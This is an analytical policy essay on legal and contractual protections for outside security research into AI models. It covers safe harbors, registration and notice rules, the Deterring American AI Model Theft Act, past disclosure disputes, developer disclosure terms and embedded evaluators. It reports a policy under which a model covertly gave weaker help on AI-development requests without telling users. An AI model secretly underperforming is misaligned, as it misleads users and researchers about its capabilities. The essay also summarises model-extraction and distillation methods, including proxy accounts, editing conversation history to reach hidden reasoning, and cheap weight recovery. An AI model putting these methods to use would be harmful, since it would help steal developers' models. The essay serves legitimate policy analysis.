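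A draft from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, is closer to what Longpre and colleagues wanted for flaw research on the models themselves. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* reports that the draft recommends that developers publish a disclosure policy and offer a safe harbor to outside safety researchers who act in good faith. But the draft is guidance, and NIST had not finished it by August 2026, more than a year after the last comment period closed. Congress had made no more progress. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would stop states from adopting or enforcing some AI laws, but it does not address security research.

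NIST's draft also recommends special support for "vetted external researchers". Several developers already run such programs. Disclose.io asks these developers to define "vetted" in writing, so that researchers without institutional backing can qualify.

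## Would registration or prior notice keep out people trying to copy a model?

Developers that vet outside researchers do so partly to keep out people who would copy their models. This can work only if copiers pose as researchers, or would do so without vetting. The most detailed public account of how copiers get access is Anthropic's from February 2026, which covers three campaigns against its Claude models. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

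### 667 exchanges per account

Anthropic's totals of 16 million exchanges and 24,000 fraudulent accounts average about 667 exchanges per account. A programmer who uses Claude all day could reach that number within weeks.

The average differed widely between campaigns. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came from "hundreds" of accounts, so those accounts averaged at least 3,400 each. The accounts behind the other two campaigns averaged roughly 560. If Anthropic suspended every account that passed 3,000 exchanges, it would catch an average Moonshot account but miss an average MiniMax one. It would also suspend a researcher who sent ten thousand prompts in a weekend. A lower threshold would catch more copiers, but also many paying customers.

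Links between accounts revealed the campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times. Anthropic used data attached to the requests to trace DeepSeek's campaign to particular researchers there, and the data from Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

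A registration form names the person behind one account, which adds little to this kind of investigation, but it could help the developer rule people out. If forty accounts at one university send nearly identical prompts, the developer might learn from a form that they belong to a class project. That would protect the students more than it would hinder someone trying to copy the model.

All of these claims come from Anthropic. According to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, none of the three accused companies had responded publicly when the story appeared. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, also writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts.

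Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs bought it from proxy services that resell it. When Anthropic bans one of a service's accounts, another takes its place. A lab that buys access this way never has to fill in a research form. Still, some people exploited security research programs to get accounts, so research status must be somewhat useful to copiers.

Anthropic tightened its checks on those programs in February. In July, a senior White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's newer Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). If the accusation is right, the tighter checks did not keep Moonshot out for long, though it may have used a different route.

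### Who would claim an exemption?

A condition on an exemption affects only people who want the exemption, which here means researchers and any copiers who would otherwise have claimed to be researchers. A lab that uses a proxy service to copy a model has already broken Anthropic's terms and has no plan to defend itself as a researcher, so it would carry on as before if Anthropic made researchers register.

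We should expect few copiers to claim a legal safe harbor, because a promise not to sue does little for a company in China, which an American developer would struggle to sue anyway. More would probably claim a technical safe harbor, which is a promise not to suspend accounts, because suspensions interrupt their supply of data.

As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 researchers want to test a developer's models and 50 groups want to copy them. If the exemption protects only against lawsuits, perhaps 5 of the 50 groups would claim it. The developer makes everyone register and checks their details. This stops 4 of those 5 groups, but it also deters 200 researchers, who fear retaliation or have no institution to vouch for them. The developer loses 50 researchers for each group it stops, and the other 46 groups carry on.

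If the exemption also protects accounts, 30 of the copiers might claim it. Registration that works equally well would stop 24 of them, and the number of projects lost for each copier stopped would fall to about 8.

A notice with no checks or waiting would deter fewer researchers but also stop fewer copiers. Suppose it deters 20 researchers and stops one in five of the copiers who would have claimed the exemption.

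| Rule (all numbers invented) | Copiers who would claim the exemption | Copiers stopped | Researchers deterred | Projects lost per copier stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with checks, exemption from lawsuits only | 5 | 4 | 200 | 50 |
| Registration with checks, accounts also protected | 30 | 24 | 200 | about 8 |
| Simple notice, exemption from lawsuits only | 5 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Simple notice, accounts also protected | 30 | 6 | 20 | about 3 |

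In general, the number of researchers deterred for each copier stopped is *Rd* / *Cqs*, where *R* is the number of researchers, *d* is the share of them the rule deters, *C* is the number of copiers, *q* is the share of copiers who would claim the exemption, and *s* is the share of those claimants the rule stops. Someone who thinks stopping one copier is worth losing 20 research projects should want registration for an exemption that protects accounts, but not for one that covers only lawsuits.

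The word "stopped" overstates the effect of registration, because a copier who fails the check can go to a proxy service the next day. If half of those who fail do this, the number of projects per copier stopped doubles, to 100 in the first row and about 17 in the second.

There are no good public figures for *d*, *q* or *s*. We can't tell from the open letter that NTIA cited in 2024 how many researchers would refuse to register. Some of the 200 might do their studies anyway, without protection and at greater risk to themselves.

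The formula also counts every copier and every project equally. But MiniMax took nearly 90 times as much from Claude as DeepSeek did, and one of the deterred researchers might have found the hole in OpenAI's encrypted reasoning before the copiers did.

### What a record is good for

The best argument for registration is that it helps a developer after it catches someone trying to copy its model. A form creates a dated record of who the researcher is, which accounts they use and what they say they plan to do. Suppose someone registers a study of refusals in forty languages and then collects 200,000 worked solutions to programming problems. The developer can compare the plan with the logs instead of guessing at motives. A false statement made to get protection would probably also give the developer a stronger legal claim than a breach of its standard terms.

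Registration also stops copiers from inventing a research purpose after they are caught. If researchers don't have to register, a copier whose account the developer suspends can write a research plan that evening and claim to have had it all along, which is a real weakness of judging conduct only afterwards.

These advantages matter most against people who have a reputation to lose and are within reach of American courts. At the 2024 copyright hearing, Reed imagined a security testing company that copies a competitor under the pretense of research. Such a company has customers and assets, so it would take a serious risk by signing a false research plan. A lab in Shanghai that buys access through a proxy would risk much less.

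A researcher can also create a record without telling the developer. Medical researchers often register their plans publicly before a trial so that they can't change the question once they see the results. Someone testing an AI model could leave a dated plan with a university or an archive and produce it only if the developer objects. This would guard against research excuses invented afterward almost as well as a form sent to the developer, and it should deter far fewer researchers. It wouldn't prevent an automated suspension, but the researcher could use the plan in an appeal.

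### False names and real institutions

A network that can run 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once can also register under a false name. The developer could make this harder by asking for a university email address or a supervisor's signature. But if the filters treat registered accounts more leniently, one false registration could be as useful as hundreds of ordinary fraudulent accounts. Copiers would then have a good reason to steal a real researcher's login details.

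A company trying to copy a model could also register through a front, such as a small institute with a website and a few published papers. The developer could respond by accepting only well-known universities, but that would exclude independent testers like Southen, the artist whom Midjourney suspended.

Registration can't rule out copying even when the applicant works at a well-known university. A professor might honestly register a study of how Claude reasons, and a doctoral student who also works for an AI company might pass the data to that company. The form would be accurate and still not reveal the risk. An independent body might vet applicants more fairly than a developer would, but it would be relying on the same form.

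Anthropic's newer defences depend much less on who the customer is. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article by 许 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, explains that copiers most want the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. In Anthropic's tests, a model distilled from full records of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning scored 80.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, while one distilled from summaries scored 71.8 percent.

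Anthropic made its models' full reasoning harder to get. It stopped some accounts from editing conversation history, which copiers had done to get at protected reasoning. It also used classifiers to block requests for the reasoning in another form, such as a translation, and it sets tighter usage limits for accounts that keep trying. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic credits these measures with a 90 to 99 percent fall in the reasoning that copiers could extract, and that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts.

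None of these measures requires Anthropic to decide whether a customer is a researcher. The closest they come to an identity check is the age of the account. Anthropic first applied the limit on editing to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026, because it saw the most distillation abuse among new accounts. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies the limit to every account that uses its API.

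These defences also hinder researchers. A tester may edit a conversation's history to see how a model behaves when it appears to have already agreed to a harmful request, and the new limit may block that. Someone studying whether reasoning leaks would repeatedly set off the classifiers and end up with a smaller allowance. Registration could instead be an optional way for researchers to get a limit lifted. Those who didn't register would keep the same access as any other customer.

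### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

In April 2026, Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced a bill against copying AI models, H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would not require anyone to register, but the developer's permission would matter a great deal. It would direct the government to identify foreign copiers and publish their names, and could lead to trade restrictions and sanctions.

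The bill's definition of a "model extraction attack" has two parts. Someone must extract a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to "replicate, develop, train, or improve another AI model". They must also do at least one of the following:

- get around an access control, an identity check or a regional restriction
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to build another model

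The purpose requirement protects most flaw research well. Someone who tests whether a chatbot's safeguards work in Zulu is not building another model. But the government may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume, structure and timing of the queries, their focus on particular capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development timeline.

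The researcher with the forty languages sends ten thousand similar prompts concentrated on one capability. If colleagues help from their own accounts, the prompts are also coordinated. A match with another model's development would be better evidence of copying, but companies now release models so often that a coincidental match wouldn't be hard to find.

These are sensible clues, and Anthropic used many of them. Under the bill, officials must also consider the totality of circumstances, which should include evidence in the researcher's favor, such as a dated research plan or a prompt report to the developer. So although the bill doesn't require notice, a cautious foreign researcher might give it anyway.

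The bill's definition of an attack excludes "model training activities" that comply with the owner's terms, fall within a "permitted exception" or have the owner's express authorization. The bill does not define a permitted exception. The phrase may refer to exceptions in other laws, or to exceptions that developers write into their own policies. If it refers only to developers' policies, training is excluded only when the owner allows it, and the owner might refuse for bad reasons.

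An academic might train a small model on a chatbot's answers to study the chatbot's flaws. HackerOne's safe harbor statement would probably protect that work. Under H.R. 8283, however, training any other model meets the purpose requirement, so the work would count as a model extraction attack if the chatbot's terms forbid training on its answers and the owner hasn't agreed to the study.

The bill's penalties for extraction apply to foreign people and organizations, so American researchers would not be targets. Any foreign person who attempts an extraction attack would count as an "entity of concern", even without a connection to China, Russia or another country of concern. A doctoral student in Zurich could therefore qualify. The bill does not define a "United States person", so it is unclear whether the penalties would apply to a foreign student at an American university.

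The government could put the student in Zurich on a public AI Model Extraction Attackers List for up to five years. It could also restrict exports to the student through the Commerce Department's Entity List, or freeze the student's American assets. An American colleague who violated the sanctions by dealing with the student could face penalties too. As introduced, the bill has no procedure for contesting a place on the attackers list.

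In practice the risk is probably small. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), predicts that the bill would subject very few additional people and organizations to penalties. The office expects the information sharing and reports to require the equivalent of five full-time employees, who would presumably concentrate on large companies. Researchers may still avoid a project if they can't rule out ending up on such a list.

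The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, 2026. In June, Huizenga offered it as an amendment to a larger bill. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) has the same definition and exclusion, but gives the State Department's tasks to the Commerce Department. The proposal had not become law by November 15, when Hansen (2026) was still urging the government to pass it in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

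In October, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) described a proposal to have NIST help companies counter foreign distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee's November report also recommends penalizing illicit extraction.

Supporters of H.R. 8283 have noticed the problem for researchers. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, argues that federal sanctions should not depend on a private company's terms of service, which change often and forbid much harmless conduct. Maldonado would define extraction as intentional account fraud combined with systematic efforts to extract a model's capabilities. Maldonado would also have Congress add safe harbors for academic research, security testing and open-source development, and have the government publish a summary of its evidence against anyone it put on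 the list.

The fraud requirement would help a great deal because most researchers use their own names. It would also cover the campaigns Anthropic described. It would miss a copier who worked patiently through genuine accounts, but that copier would be easier to trace. Maldonado doesn't propose specific conditions for the research safe harbor. If Congress wrote a safe harbor, it could require prior notice, but the foreign labs the bill targets are the least likely to send notice.

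### When extraction is the research

So far, flaw research has been distinguishable from extraction by its purpose, even where the traffic looks the same. But in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, Daniel Paleka and colleagues studied extraction itself, asking whether an ordinary customer could recover part of a commercial model's weights.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" recovered the whole final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in queries. It also determined the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one measure of a model's size, and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. Nobody can run a model with only its final layer, but taking any of a model's weights usually requires breaking into a company's systems, and this attack did not.

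The researchers got OpenAI's approval before they extracted the layers, worked with the company to confirm the result, and then deleted the data. They agreed to OpenAI's request not to publish the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also notified every company they knew to be vulnerable, and OpenAI and Google changed their services to make the attack harder.

An identity check might have wrongly flagged this project, because many of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. On a registration form, the project would have looked like a request from a rival's employees to take some of OpenAI's weights. The team also included university researchers and someone from OpenAI, and it probably had better contacts at OpenAI than most outsiders do.

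Prior approval seems to have worked well in this case. It gave OpenAI some control over what happened to its secret parameters, and it let the researchers confirm their result without a legal dispute. It did not keep out copiers, because a copier who found the same weakness would have spent the $20 and told nobody. H.R. 8283 would not have covered the approved work, because its definition includes only unauthorized extraction. Without approval, the foreign members of the team would have had to argue that they were not trying to build another model.

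The researchers also needed approval for only part of their work, since they could develop and test their method on open models without anyone's permission. If OpenAI had refused, they could still have warned that the method worked on open models, but they could not have published recovered weights to prove that it worked on OpenAI's models.

This suggests limiting prior approval to cases where a researcher would take a substantial amount of something the developer keeps secret. For example, a researcher needs only a short sample to show that encrypted reasoning leaks. A sensible rule could allow that sample without permission and require approval for anything larger. The forty-language study would not need approval, because a chatbot's refusals are not secret.

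### Limiting what people do with an exemption

A safe harbor could also limit what researchers do. It might cap the number of queries, forbid training competing models, or require researchers to delete the answers they collect. Copiers who never claim the safe harbor would ignore these conditions too. But the conditions don't require researchers to identify themselves before they start, and some limit how much a copier posing as a researcher can collect.

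| Condition | Effect on someone posing as a researcher | Cost to a real researcher | Can the developer check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on queries per project | Limits how much data one false project can collect | May rule out large statistical studies | Yes, if it knows which accounts belong to the project |
| No training of competing models | Makes it harder to defend the copying as research | Small, if the rule allows research models | Usually only later, and with difficulty |
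| Deletion of the model's answers | Almost none, since an impostor can keep a copy | Loses evidence that other researchers may need | Hardly ever |

A cap on each account would restrict researchers more than people trying to copy a model. If Anthropic had limited every account to 1,000 exchanges, 24,000 accounts could still have collected 24 million, more than the three campaigns took. A researcher running 10,000 prompts over a weekend from one account would have had to stop after 1,000.

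A cap on the number of prompts in each protected project works better. A cap of 30,000, for example, would be enough for the study that measures a 2 percent failure rate in forty languages. MiniMax would have needed more than 430 false projects to collect its 13 million exchanges, but DeepSeek would have needed only five for its 150,000. The 16,000 suspicious prompts that OpenAI saw over two days in July would have fitted within a single project, so a cap protects against bulk copying but not against every small attack on something valuable. The cap would have blocked the attack on ada and babbage, which took millions of queries and was cheap only because each one was tiny, so Carlini and colleagues would have needed OpenAI's permission to exceed it.

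To apply the cap across several accounts, the developer has to know which accounts to count together. Researchers could list their accounts when they claim protection, for instance after a filter flags them, without having to register before they start. Until they did, ordinary limits would apply.

The ban on training competing models targets the actual harm most closely, and it doesn't restrict how many questions researchers ask or what they publish. Its main weakness is enforcement, because the developer can't see how the answers are used. Anthropic could compare MiniMax's traffic with the company's public product plans, but a smaller firm might not have public plans to compare. Drafters would also have to define "competing". A university that releases a free chatbot trained on Claude's answers has no commercial motive but might still take customers from Anthropic.

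Developers may try to enforce such a ban by looking for requests from people who build models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes a similar attempt by Anthropic in 2026. When Claude Fable 5 detected a request aimed at developing leading AI models, it could give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry in June, Anthropic apologized and said it would make the limits visible.

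A hidden limit is worse for a flaw researcher than a refusal. A researcher measuring how well the model writes training code, or how reliably it spots errors in an experiment, could unknowingly publish results for a deliberately weakened version. After a visible refusal, the researcher at least knows that the test has failed and has something to appeal.

Requiring researchers to delete their data is the weakest of these conditions against copying, since someone posing as a researcher will keep it. Deletion made sense for Carlini and colleagues, who held parameters from OpenAI's models and had already confirmed the result with the company, but much less so for a study of harmful answers, where the saved answers may be the only lasting evidence.

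The greater danger is that researchers publish a large collection of a model's answers and someone trying to copy the model downloads it without ever querying the model. A rule on publication would address that more directly than a duty to delete data. Researchers could publish their prompts, the failure rates and a few dozen examples, and share the rest with people who want to check the results.

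## When does a duty to notify become a developer's veto?

A duty to notify becomes a veto when researchers have no safe way to go ahead without the developer's cooperation. Telling a developer about the research gives it a chance to stop the work. The developer might refuse permission, ignore the message, keep asking for more time, close the researchers' accounts, ask a court to forbid publication, or change the system before the test.

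Four disputes from before the chatbot era show what companies and agencies have done with advance warning. They were about car keys, subway fares, digital music and political advertising.

### Court orders

In 2012, Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham and two colleagues at Radboud University in the Netherlands found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys that stops the engine from starting without the right key. They told the chip's manufacturer that November, nine months before they were due to present a paper at a security conference. Volkswagen, which used the chip in several of its brands, heard about the paper only later. It asked the researchers to leave out the chip's secret algorithm, and they refused.

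In June 2013, the High Court in London temporarily barred researchers from publishing a paper on a car-key algorithm (*Volkswagen v Garcia*). The researchers had worked out the algorithm from car-key software sold online, and the judge thought the software's makers had probably obtained the algorithm improperly. He accepted that academic freedom mattered but gave more weight to the risk that criminals would use the paper to steal cars. The paper appeared in August 2015, two years late, with one sentence removed.

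Nine months' notice did not secure the right to publish. But the researchers had notified only the chip maker, and Volkswagen could fairly complain that it had much less time. If someone finds a flaw in an online shop's chatbot and tells only the model's developer, the shop could object to publication for the same reason.

The parties settled before trial, so no court finally decided whether publishing the full paper would have been unlawful. The order also depended heavily on where the algorithm came from, which would be irrelevant to a jailbreak found by typing ordinary prompts. Volkswagen also had a better argument for delay than most AI developers do, because it could not repair millions of cars with an overnight update. Nobody knows whether the two years of secrecy prevented any thefts.

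The notice was much shorter in *Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority v. Anderson* (2008). Three MIT students planned to describe weaknesses in the Boston subway's fare cards at the DEF CON hacker conference on August 10. They met transit officials on August 4 and said they would leave out key details. The authority sued on August 8. The next day a federal judge temporarily barred the students from revealing anything that would help people get around the fare system, and they cancelled the talk.

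On August 19, a second judge refused the authority's request to extend the ban for five months. The authority had relied on the part of the CFAA that prohibits transmitting harmful code to a computer, which the judge thought probably did not cover a talk to an audience. The order had lasted only ten days, but by then the conference was over. The order also failed to keep the flaws secret, because the organizers had already handed out the slides and the authority had included a confidential report by the students in its public court filings.

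The case does not show what the transit authority would have done with more time. Six days is very little time for an authority to check a claim about its whole fare system, let alone fix the problem. That is a reason to require more than a week's notice, but not to require the authority's consent.

An American developer would probably find it harder to get a lasting order than Volkswagen did, since American courts are very reluctant to ban speech before publication. But the judge in Boston ended the ban because of the CFAA's wording, so his decision gives little guidance on how free speech law would apply to a paper on an AI flaw.

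### Threats and suspensions

A company may be able to block publication with a threatening letter, without a court order. In September 2000, the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a group of music and technology companies, invited the public to try to remove the digital watermarks it planned to use against piracy. A team led by Edward Felten of Princeton succeeded. Winners had to sign a confidentiality agreement to collect the prize money, so the team gave up any claim to it and wrote a paper.

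On April 9, 2001, 17 days before Felten was due to present the paper, a lawyer for the recording industry warned him in a letter that publication could expose the team to legal action under the DMCA. The researchers withdrew the paper on April 26, the day of the scheduled talk, and then asked a federal court to declare that they had a right to publish. The industry said it had never intended to sue. Felten presented the paper on August 15, 111 days late, and in November the court dismissed the case because there was no longer a live dispute.

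*Felten v. Recording Industry Association of America* therefore left open whether the paper violated the DMCA, and the industry never had to defend its threat. The letter took little effort to send, but it delayed the paper by nearly four months. The industry had invited the attack, so it could hardly claim that the researchers had surprised it.

Facebook tried to stop a New York University research project without suing. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy ran the project, the Ad Observatory, which studied political advertising using Ad Observer, a browser extension that let volunteers share the ads Facebook showed them. Facebook says it told the researchers in the summer of 2020, before they launched the extension, that the extension would break the company's terms. In October it sent a letter demanding that they shut the project down and delete the data.

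They continued, and on August 3, 2021, Facebook disabled their accounts and cut off their access to its research tools. Edelson said this happened hours after she told the company that the team was studying misinformation about the January 6 attack on the US Capitol. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and cited its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Two days later, a senior FTC official wrote to Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that the settlement did not prevent exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

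The suspension cost Edelson and McCoy data for later work, but it did not stop publication. Volunteers could still use the extension, and that November the two researchers presented a study of misinformation on Facebook using data they had already collected. The timing doesn't prove that Facebook acted because of the January 6 study, since it had objected to the extension for a year. Because there was no court case, nobody outside the company has been able to test its explanation under oath.

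All four disputes are famous because they went badly. Researchers who gave notice and published on time, as Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did with ChatGPT's memorized training data, seldom leave court records, so we can't infer from these four cases how often notice leads to obstruction. In each case, the company or agency used powers it already had, such as copyright claims or control over accounts. A duty to notify would neither create nor remove those powers, but notice gave the company or agency more time to use them.

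### Silence and changed systems

Under an approval rule, a company can stop a project by ignoring the request, as one company ignored the email from Longpre's lab at MIT. The problem grows when a study covers several companies. If each of five companies has an independent 80 percent chance of approving a project within a month, all five will do so only about a third of the time.

If the researchers drop companies that don't answer, their comparison will leave out the least cooperative developers, whose models may well most need testing.

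A change to the system before a test is harder to detect than a refusal. Suppose a researcher announces on June 1 that she will start testing a chatbot's safeguards in Zulu on June 15. On June 1 the safeguards fail 30 percent of the time. The developer adds a filter on June 10, and the researcher measures a failure rate of 3 percent. Her result is accurate for the second half of June, but people who used the chatbot in May faced a risk ten times as high.

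The developer has done nothing wrong in this example. Zulu speakers are safer, and a developer that fixes a flaw quickly deserves some credit. But readers of the study will conclude that the company's ordinary testing works well in Zulu, even though the announcement prompted the fix. If the company neglects twenty other languages, nobody will know until someone announces a test of each.

A dishonest developer could go further and apply the filter only to the researcher's registered account. None of the four disputes involved anything like this. A company that tried it would take a large risk, since one test from an unregistered account could expose it, but a registration rule that forbids testing from other accounts would remove that check.

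A model can change during a study even if the developer hasn't been notified. In *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024), Brown and Jaycox of Google explain that differences in tuning can make an issue disappear and reappear. A researcher can protect against this by collecting a baseline sample before telling the developer anything and recording the date of every prompt.

### The developers' case for notice

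Developers have strong reasons to want private reports. Suppose a hostile web page can take over someone's AI agent and make it forward their email. Only the developer can fix that for everyone, and until it does, each person who learns the method is another possible attacker. OpenAI (2025) gives this reason in its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities for asking researchers to stay quiet until it has a solution or a sufficient mitigation.

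Private reports also help prevent false alarms. Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year of its AI bug bounty, and about one in six led a product team to make a change. Some of the others probably described real problems outside the program's scope. But Brown and Jaycox say that staff sometimes cannot reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear video. Staff may then be unable to tell whether the reporter made an error or the failure happens once in a hundred tries.

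If a failure happens once in a hundred tries, someone who tries 50 times will see nothing about 60 percent of the time. It takes roughly 300 tries to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. This is a reason not to let a developer block publication merely because its staff couldn't reproduce a flaw. A few weeks' notice gives the developer time to run that many tries, and it may save the researcher from publishing a claim based on a setting they misunderstood. Google also comments on drafts that researchers choose to share.

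Developers also want help telling tests from attacks. OpenAI gave this as the purpose of the rules of engagement in its bug bounty program, as posted on the platform Bugcrowd in July 2024. Researchers had to use only their own accounts, report flaws promptly, and stop testing if they encountered other people's data. A developer can use these rules to tell a researcher from an attacker once the report arrives, but a filter may suspend the account before then. Researchers who want protection during the test would still need the option of registering.

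The developers' best argument against fixed deadlines is that the researcher picks the date but suffers little if the fix is late. The company knows which other systems depend on the flawed part, and a rushed change to a model's safeguards could make it refuse thousands of harmless requests. This is a reasonable argument for extensions but a weaker one for letting the company decide alone, because publication would embarrass the company, which gives it a motive to exaggerate how much time it needs.

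### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ask for

| Terms | When may a researcher publish? | What does publishing early put at risk? | How do they treat jailbreaks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's disclosure policy, February 2025 | After written notice from Anthropic, with no deadline | The safe harbor | Outside the policy, though Anthropic welcomes reports by email |
| OpenAI's bug bounty rules, July 2024 | After OpenAI authorizes it, which it aims to do within 90 days | The safe harbor | No reward, but the safe harbor covers research on them |
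| OpenAI's cataloguing policy, November 2025 | After a fix or mitigation, on a timeline agreed with OpenAI | Not stated | Outside the policy |
| Google's bug bounty terms, 2024 to 2025 | After reasonable notice | Usually the reward | No reward in the main program |

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* has the same tension as its bug bounty rules on HackerOne. Researchers must wait for written notice before they reveal a vulnerability, yet Anthropic supports their right to publish and says it asks only to coordinate the timing. These positions conflict only if Anthropic never sends the notice, because a researcher who then published, even a year later, would break the policy by using a right that Anthropic supports.

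Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and to work "expeditiously" towards disclosure. A researcher could cite these promises in a dispute with the company, but neither sets a date after which the company's silence counts as agreement to disclosure.

The policy still gives Anthropic the sole discretion over good faith that Longpre and colleagues noted in 2024, and now also lets it decide whether a vulnerability exists. Anthropic says it will generally presume good faith if the researcher follows the rules, but the rules are strict. Researchers may not use tools that generate substantial traffic or keep any data they collect, and they must comply with all applicable laws. A company that wanted to withdraw protection from an unwelcome researcher could probably find a breach.

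Because Anthropic leaves jailbreaks and other "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" out of scope, the researcher testing safeguards in forty languages does not seem to need written notice before publishing. But they also can't rely on the safe harbor, so Anthropic could close their account under its ordinary terms of service.

OpenAI's 2024 rules were better on this point, since their safe harbor covered research on model behaviour "conducted in accordance with this policy". However, the policy required researchers to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorized their release, so someone who published a jailbreak without authorization might have lost the protection. The 90 days were also only a target, and nothing in the rules allowed researchers to publish if OpenAI missed it.

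OpenAI's newer bug bounty for safety problems pays for reports of some flaws that matter to people trying to copy its models, including ways to make a model reveal proprietary information about its reasoning or to evade account suspensions. The bounty still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI instead runs occasional private campaigns on particular harms, such as biological risks, and researchers must apply to take part.

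OpenAI gives itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other people's software. Under its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), it usually publishes only with the vendor's consent. But it may publish without consent if the vendor doesn't respond, hasn't acted with appropriate diligence, or disagrees with OpenAI about how serious the flaw is. It may also do so to protect the public interest. Researchers who report flaws to OpenAI get no such exceptions. OpenAI could remove much of the veto by extending these exceptions to them.

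Both Anthropic and OpenAI also say that researchers must report flaws unconditionally. This is meant to exclude extortion, such as demanding money for silence. But a researcher might write, "I will publish on March 1 whether or not you have fixed this," as Project Zero in effect does with every report. The researcher is asking for nothing in return, but a hostile lawyer could call this a threat. Anthropic asks reporters to mention any plans for publication, which suggests that giving a date is acceptable. It would be safer for both companies to say so explicitly.

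Google's terms come closest to asking researchers for notice without requiring permission to publish. Brown and Jaycox ask for reasonable notice before publication but make it a condition only of payment, and sum up the policy as "we buy bugs, not silence". As of February 2025, Google says in its general bug bounty rules that reporters who publish early will usually lose the reward, though it considers each case. A researcher who thinks the public needs to know sooner can give up the money and publish.

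Google protects researchers' accounts less well. It recommends creating a separate account for tests because it can't guarantee that it will restore an account it disables. This protects a researcher's personal email, but it doesn't help if the test account is disabled halfway through a study. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI has an exception for scientific and educational work, which might help in an appeal. Its newer AI reward program still excludes problems with the content of a model's answers, according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

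### Evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, a few outside researchers have had much closer access as embedded evaluators, working in a developer's offices and using some of its internal systems. They need the developer's permission for everything, so their contracts show which powers a developer wants to keep even when it has chosen the researchers itself.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first of these arrangements, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. METR sees this information and publishes its conclusions. Six METR employees have access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal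 AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

Even narrow redaction rights can let a developer remove much of the evidence from a report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that they depended on redacted evidence, and list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

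Anthropic also did not block an unwelcome finding. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By contrast, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

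A veto may still do harm. The reviewers had seen only Anthropic's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal than the team that later worked with much deeper access. People who know a company can block their work may also write more cautiously, which a count of redactions would not show. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, likewise needed the companies' approval to release non-public information. METR says the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

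OpenAI followed in November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research studies whether models scheme against their developers, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI had already listed principles it wanted assessors to follow, including allowing time to fix the problems they found before publication.

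Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. OpenAI approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It also receives the report before publication and may request redactions. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

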